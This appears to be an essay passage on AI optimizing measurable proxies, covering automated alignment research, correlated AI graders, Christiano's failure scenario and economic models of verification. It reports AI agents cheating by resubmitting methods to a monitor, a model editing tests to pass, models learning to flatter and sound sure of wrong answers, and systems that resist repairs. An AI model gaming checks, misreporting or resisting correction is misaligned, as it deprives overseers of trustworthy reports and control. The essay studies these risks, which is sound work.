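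*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that training can make models both more accurate and better at estimating their confidence. It trained models to give an answer and a confidence, and added a penalty, the Brier score, to the usual right-or-wrong reward. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A wrong answer given with 90 per cent confidence has a penalty of 0.81, and one given with 10 per cent confidence a penalty of 0.01. On average the penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. A model can still guess, but on average it scores lower if it presents the guess as a fact.

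### Research with a score

AI research is unusually well suited to comparing scored and unscored work, because in mid-2026 two teams gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a research job of each kind.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner worked with Anthropic on ten faults that already had benchmarks, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce it in a small model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and got a score. It could also see the other agents' results.

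The score partly addresses the problems that weighted sums cause. For each of three to five benchmarks, it measures the fraction of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the new method closes. It combines these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the nth root for n benchmarks. A method that closes 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40 per cent. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed outright if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

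For all ten faults, the agents' top methods improved results on a benchmark that the search had not used. Most of the improvements also appeared in simulated conversations of one to five turns designed to provoke bad behaviour. Gains from optimising a single benchmark did not carry over in this way, so the breadth of the score mattered.

For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

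A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the methods that the team reported came from cheating.

### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no such score. It took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. An agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work, acting as conference reviewers.

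They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with ideas much like the authors'. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after quick tests on small or artificial datasets, and ended up with thin negative results. One agent tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal could work. Both agents used less than half of their budget for running the model.

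The agents could also consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They had to submit something, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result, but a person in the same position could have changed course much earlier.

This very small study rests on two papers and five runs, including two trial runs and one repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They have published the reviews and plan to test newer models.

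The contrast fits the principle, but the missing score isn't the only difference. The scored job allowed about 150 quick attempts, while the open one was a single long project that had taken people months. An agent might also do badly on a long project that did have a score.

### Better graders and shared blind spots

One view is that this gap will close as graders improve. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if a grader could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use it as a reward and might make rapid progress. Their AI reviewers rejected both papers, but both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Stronger evidence comes from rubrics, where a better grader cut wrongly awarded credit by a factor of seven. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that splitting quality into separate criteria makes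 it possible to check work that has no right answer.

The opposing view is that graders miss the same errors as the models they grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a grader may give high marks to clinical text with errors that its model family can't recognise. Using a grader from another company only partly solves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, better graders will make fewer mistakes, but a second grader will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

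Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on this. The errors of their ten AI graders had an average correlation of 0.21, which sounds low. But the standard formula for the number of independent graders that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation),

and for ten graders this gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5. Adding more graders barely helps. A thousand of them would be worth fewer than five, because their shared errors never average out.

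Stronger models used as graders will probably stop giving credit for half-met criteria, but they can't learn from each other about a fault that none of them recognises. If such faults earn reward, training will push a model towards them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could happen in safety research, where neither people nor agents would spot the error, so everyone would wrongly believe that a system was safe.

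Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the shared errors with a small set of examples whose answers people trust. This is practical for questions about fevers, because doctors can agree on which cases are urgent. For open-ended research, even a small set takes a lot of expert time. An expert needs days to grade one agent's paper properly, which is the main reason Kirgis and colleagues studied only two.

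## What happens to a society that automates what it can measure

AI agents can try many more ideas on a problem with a benchmark than on one whose results an expert has to grade. If the rest of the economy works the same way, AI will improve quickly at tasks that can be scored and much more slowly at everything else. Some researchers fear that society would then drift towards what it can score, while others expect people to notice the drift and correct it.

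### Christiano's argument

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) imagines someone trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search it for whatever leads him to vote for Alice. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is a different problem. Trial and error can't solve it because no quick result shows whether the help was any good, so the helper has to understand why the advice is right.

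Christiano lists several pairs of goals that differ in this way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them learn what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to their knowledge |
| Raising the life satisfaction people report | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

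His first premise is that the goals on the left are already easier to pursue. A police force can reduce reported crime by making the report form longer and see the effect within a month.

The second premise is that machine learning widens this advantage, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. The chatbots that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval fit the first row of the table. Evaluators approved more of their answers after the training, although hardly more of them were correct.

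The third premise concerns repairs. Christiano expects people to spot and improve bad proxies for a while, as YouTube did when it replaced clicks with watch time. But as the systems become more complicated, people can no longer tell whether a repair has helped, so they leave the repairs to trial and error as well. Trial and error needs a measure of success, so people end up using a proxy to choose the repairs too.

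The last premise is that institutions optimise for the measures. Companies that maximise profit end up manipulating their customers and capturing their regulators. Police forces create a false sense of security and hide their failures. Legislators pass laws that seem to solve problems, and advisers convince well-meaning investors that their profits are doing good. A country that refuses to take part falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because for some time they really do get richer.

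Good evidence supports the first two premises. The argument depends most on the third, because people who could still judge the repairs could also keep the institutions on course.

### Why the change might be permanent

Christiano's story does not end with human extinction, so it describes a lasting disaster only if people can't reverse it. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, suggests five reasons why they might not be able to:

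- Competition. Police software that predicts crime can be biased, but a chief who stops using it may see reported crime rise and lose her job.
- Lobbying. People who profit from the systems oppose limits on them. Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019.
- Ambiguity. Everything that people can easily measure is improving, so reasonable people disagree about whether anything is wrong.
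- Dependence. Society can no longer function without the systems.
- Opposition. The systems themselves resist repairs.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, thought dependence and opposition were the strongest reasons to expect a permanent change. Christiano gave the same two reasons in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021): people would have no alternative to the system, and it would be powerful enough to stop them. Opposition requires far more capable AI than the other reasons do. Competition and lobbying require only ordinary companies and officials. They explain why correcting a proxy might take years, but people have overcome both before.

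Clarke also cites the British colonisation of New Zealand as a precedent. Each Maori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British made the Maori better off at first. Later the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. The example shows how a people can lose control of its future through a series of trades that each look sensible. It is weaker evidence about proxies, because the British had their own aims and did not start out as a tool the Maori had built.

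### Would people notice?

One critic of Christiano's essay answered it with a story about the mathematician George Dantzig. In the 1940s Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a fast way of finding the best solution to problems with linear equations and limits. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer selected. The first result was 500 gallons of vinegar. After he took vinegar off the list of foods, the next was 200 bouillon cubes a day, and a few attempts later he went back to a common-sense diet. The critic argued that people try a new method on everything, see where it fails and stop using it there. People still care about love and justice even though computers can't calculate them.

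Defenders of the essay had two replies. The first was that Dantzig's program only gave advice, and he could see that the vinegar it recommended was a mistake, whereas the systems that worry Christiano act on their own and make subtler mistakes. The second was that the argument applies only once AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent of it, which has no precedent. That may be true, but then nobody could test the argument until it was nearly too late to act on the result.

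The care-management software that underestimated the needs of Black patients is a better test than Dantzig's diet, because its fault was hard to see and affected real decisions. Outside researchers could find the fault because the hospital had blood tests and diagnoses that the software had not influenced. A new label then removed most of the fault. Christiano's police force also controls the crime records, so a researcher checking its claims would need another source, such as a survey of victims.

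Clarke and Shah disagreed about how easily people could catch such tampering. Clarke noted that officials who tamper with figures tend to get caught, as happened with CompStat, the New York police's crime-statistics programme. Clarke also noted that machine-learning systems are harder to inspect than human institutions. Shah replied that these systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual officials with AI shouldn't make much difference. Clarke accepted that the story is closer to replacing individuals than whole institutions, but thought competition might favour new kinds of organisation that people can't follow.

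The same critic pointed out at the end of the 2010s that machine learning was already widespread and that nothing like Christiano's story seemed to be happening. Some readers replied that social media was an example. Later experiments only partly support them. Engagement ranking selects angrier posts, but any effect researchers found on political hostility was small.

Another reader objected to the argument, expecting people to use capable AI systems to improve their own reasoning and so keep the ability to judge repairs. Christiano thought it most likely that people would avoid a catastrophe. He also agreed that AI need not always favour measurable goals. His argument is about methods that try many things and do more of what works.

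The problem with this hope is that people would have to trust the AI's help. One participant in the discussion argued that this is safe only if people can check the AI's proposals, and that if they could, supervising AI would have been fairly easy all along. This goes a little too far, since checking a proposal is often easier than coming up with it. Still, much depends on the cost of checking, which is the subject of a recent economic model.

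### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Economics offers a reason to expect that society would not neglect unmeasured work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the two kinds of work need each other:

effective labour = (unmeasured work)^(1 − α) × (measured work)^α.

If α is one half and machines make measured work four times as plentiful, effective labour doubles, and so does the value of an extra hour of unmeasured work. Pay for unmeasured work should therefore rise and attract people to it.

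Catalini, Hui and Wu are less optimistic than this formula suggests, because in their model machines' work counts only if people can verify it. They compare two costs for every task. With the tasks ranked from 0 (the easiest to automate) to 1 (the hardest), the costs are

cost to automate = rank / computing power

cost to verify = wage × time until the outcome is known / experience.

Experience means the checker's experience, which lets an expert judge a piece of work without waiting for the outcome. A company automates a task if doing so costs less than the wage. It can afford to check the result if that costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on checking. The measurability gap is then

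share of tasks that are cheap to automate − share of tasks that people can afford to check.

The two thresholds divide all work into four zones. Here is one example task for each:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: proving a theorem in Lean | Runaway risk zone: writing a company's ten-year strategy |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: repairing a leaking tap | Pure tacit zone: bringing up a child |

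Lean software can check a mathematical proof, and a homeowner can see whether a repaired tap still drips. Parents may wait twenty years to find out how well they raised their child, and even then much else will have influenced the outcome. Business strategy is the dangerous case because a language model can write a persuasive strategy for a few dollars, but the company won't know for years whether it was any good. Catalini, Hui and Wu compare such cases to thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

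To see how the zones change, suppose there are 100 tasks and computing power doubles while the cost of checking stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone | 30 | 55 |
| Runaway risk zone | 10 | 25 |
| Human artisan zone | 40 | 15 |
| Pure tacit zone | 20 | 5 |
| Cheap to automate | 40 | 80 |
| Affordable to check | 70 | 70 |
| **Measurability gap** | **−30** | **+10** |

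The gap always equals the runaway zone minus the artisan zone, so it can mislead. Before the change it is negative, although machines already do ten tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge this, but they still use the gap to calculate how far AI systems drift from what people intend. In their model, alignment (from 0 to 1) settles at

T / (T + η × gap),

where T is the share of people's time that goes into steering and checking, and η is how strongly the gap pulls the systems off course. With η = 1 and a gap of 0.1, alignment settles at 0.5 if people spend a tenth of their time on oversight and at 0.83 if they spend half. If the gap is zero or negative, the model treats it as zero and alignment reaches 1, however little time people spend. That can't be right for the first column of the table, where ten tasks already go unchecked.

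### Why the gap might widen

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the gap to grow from both sides. Cheaper computing makes more tasks worth automating, and checking gets more expensive because fewer people learn how to do it. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at

(time spent on routine work + time spent on practice) / rate of forgetting.

If automation halves the routine work and people don't get practice some other way, experience eventually halves, and each check costs twice as much at the same wage. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the missing junior loop. As early evidence, they cite a 2025 study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other workers. A fall in hiring today would be an early sign of a shortage of experts in fifteen years, but it doesn't establish that there will be one. The equation also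 leaves out what people learn from checking, which might be a lot in medicine or law.

The corrections and reviews that experts give a system become training data, so by supervising it they help automate the work that gave them their expertise.

Companies may also have too little reason to check. Suppose a check costs $200 and prevents $1,000 of expected damage. The check is worth doing, but a company that would pay for only a tenth of the damage would spend $200 to save $100, so it is better off not checking. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that companies often ship code that nobody has reviewed properly.

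### Does checking have to stay expensive?

The model is theoretical and has not been calibrated to data. The wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power are all assumed, and there is no estimate of how many real tasks fall into each zone or how fast the gap is growing. The prediction that the gap will widen depends on the assumption, built into the two cost formulas, that more computing power makes it cheaper to do a task but not to check it.

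This assumption is mostly false for mathematics, where Lean's kernel checks millions of steps and a person needs to read only the statement. Catalini, Hui and Wu treat proofs as easy to verify, but they also count a check as machine work once it becomes a measurable procedure, such as running a unit test. If checking stops counting as human whenever it becomes cheap, the human part will look expensive whatever happens to the total cost.

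The assumption seems much more plausible for other work. Experts still need days to judge an open-ended research paper, and faster computers don't shorten the years it takes for a strategy to succeed or fail.

Training more experts might not solve the problem either. In one version of the model, wages rise faster than experience, so an expert with four times the experience might check work four times as fast but earn eight times as much. Each check would then cost twice as much. In the simpler version, where the wage is fixed, the same expert would cut the cost to a quarter. Which version is more accurate is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between fields such as software and surgery.

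People also don't have to check everything. A manager who examines 400 randomly chosen pieces of work out of a million can estimate the share of bad ones to within about 5 percentage points, and 400 would also be enough for ten million. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect companies to rely on such sampling, but in their model work outside the sample counts as unverified. That is too pessimistic for common faults, because the manager can infer a lot about the rest from a good sample, but it is fair for rare disasters. If one piece in 10,000 has a dangerous flaw, a sample of 400 has only a 4 per cent chance of including a flawed piece.

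Another way to cut the cost of checking is to let AI check AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu assume that this makes drift much worse because the checking model has the same blind spots as the model it checks. Language models do share many errors, so extra graders add less than independent ones would, but a second grader still catches some mistakes. AI checking would be worse than none only if people trusted the graders too much and stopped checking the work themselves. That could easily happen, but the size of the penalty in Catalini, Hui and Wu's model is a guess.

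### More code, slightly more software

Software is a good place to look for a bottleneck in checking, because AI writes code very cheaply and people still decide what to release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and software releases by 30 per cent. At the highest figure for activity, that is about 2.2 times as much coding per release as before.

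The model predicts a difference of this kind. If people can review only so much code, more of it will wait for review or be thrown away. But the bottleneck could also be deciding what is worth building. Programmers who can get five drafts as easily as one may ask for five and keep the best, and a release might contain more features than it used to. The two percentages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

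Releases have grown more slowly than the code, which counts a little against the most pessimistic version of the model, in which companies release whatever the machines produce. If most companies did that, releases should have grown nearly as fast as the code. It would help to know how many faults users find in each release. A rise would suggest that reviewers are letting more faults through, while a steady rate would suggest that they are holding back the extra code.

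### Acemoglu's narrower systems

In the autumn of 2026 several newspapers carried *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, an article by the Nobel prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2026) blames the recent hacking by AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, on the way companies train models rather than on models becoming too clever to control. He says reinforcement learning pushes a model towards user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores, and the model learns to cheat, flatter and sound sure of wrong answers. He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine and no working brakes.

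Acemoglu also suspects that the damage spreads from one task to others, though he says nobody can be sure. Companies train one general model for coding, then for legal work, then for mathematics, and each round adjusts the parameters that all the tasks share. A trick the model learns for one score may therefore distort how it behaves everywhere else. There is some evidence for this. When Redwood Research trained a model to pass coding tasks by editing the tests, the model also became more responsive to graders' preferences about coding style, which had nothing to do with the tests.

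He proposes that developers use simpler metrics, which he thinks are harder to game, and build applications for single domains, each with its own carefully chosen measure. A model that does only legal work might still over-optimize for its legal metric, but this shouldn't cause trouble in other domains.

The case for narrow domains is stronger than the case for simple metrics. The boat in CoastRunners had one game to play and a simple score, and it still didn't finish the race. Hospitals used the care-management software for one purpose, and its metric was also very simple. When AI agents worked on faults such as sycophancy, the lasting gains came from a score that combined several benchmarks. Developers probably need metrics that cover more of what people want, and these tend to be more complicated.

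Narrow systems would limit how far a fault spreads, but they would not prevent the fault. A legal model that learned to reassure clients instead of warning them would still harm those clients. Acemoglu thinks the realistic option is an application that uses only some of a general model's abilities. But if a company has already trained the general model on dozens of flawed scores, restricting what customers can ask it to do would not remove the distortion. His proposal would then require separate copies of the model, each trained further for one domain only, which would cost more and lose whatever benefit training in one domain brings to another.

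Competition is another obstacle. Catalini told Murray that calls to restrict AI to assisting human workers are unlikely to succeed, because companies are under too much pressure to use the technology fully. He was not responding to Acemoglu, whose proposal is different, but it faces the same pressure. A developer that gave up its general model while its rivals kept theirs would lose customers, and Acemoglu doesn't explain how to get all developers to change together.

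Catalini, Hui and Wu would instead make companies pay for the damage their systems do, through strict liability or compulsory insurance. The company in the earlier example would then run the $200 check, because skipping it would cost $1,000. This approach requires no agreement on how general a model may be, and it gives companies a reason to find cheaper ways of checking. But a court can award damages only for harm that somebody can detect and trace to the system. That is feasible for a hacked server or a bad prescription, but it would be much harder for the police force in Christiano's story, whose citizens feel safe and don't know which crimes are missing from the records.
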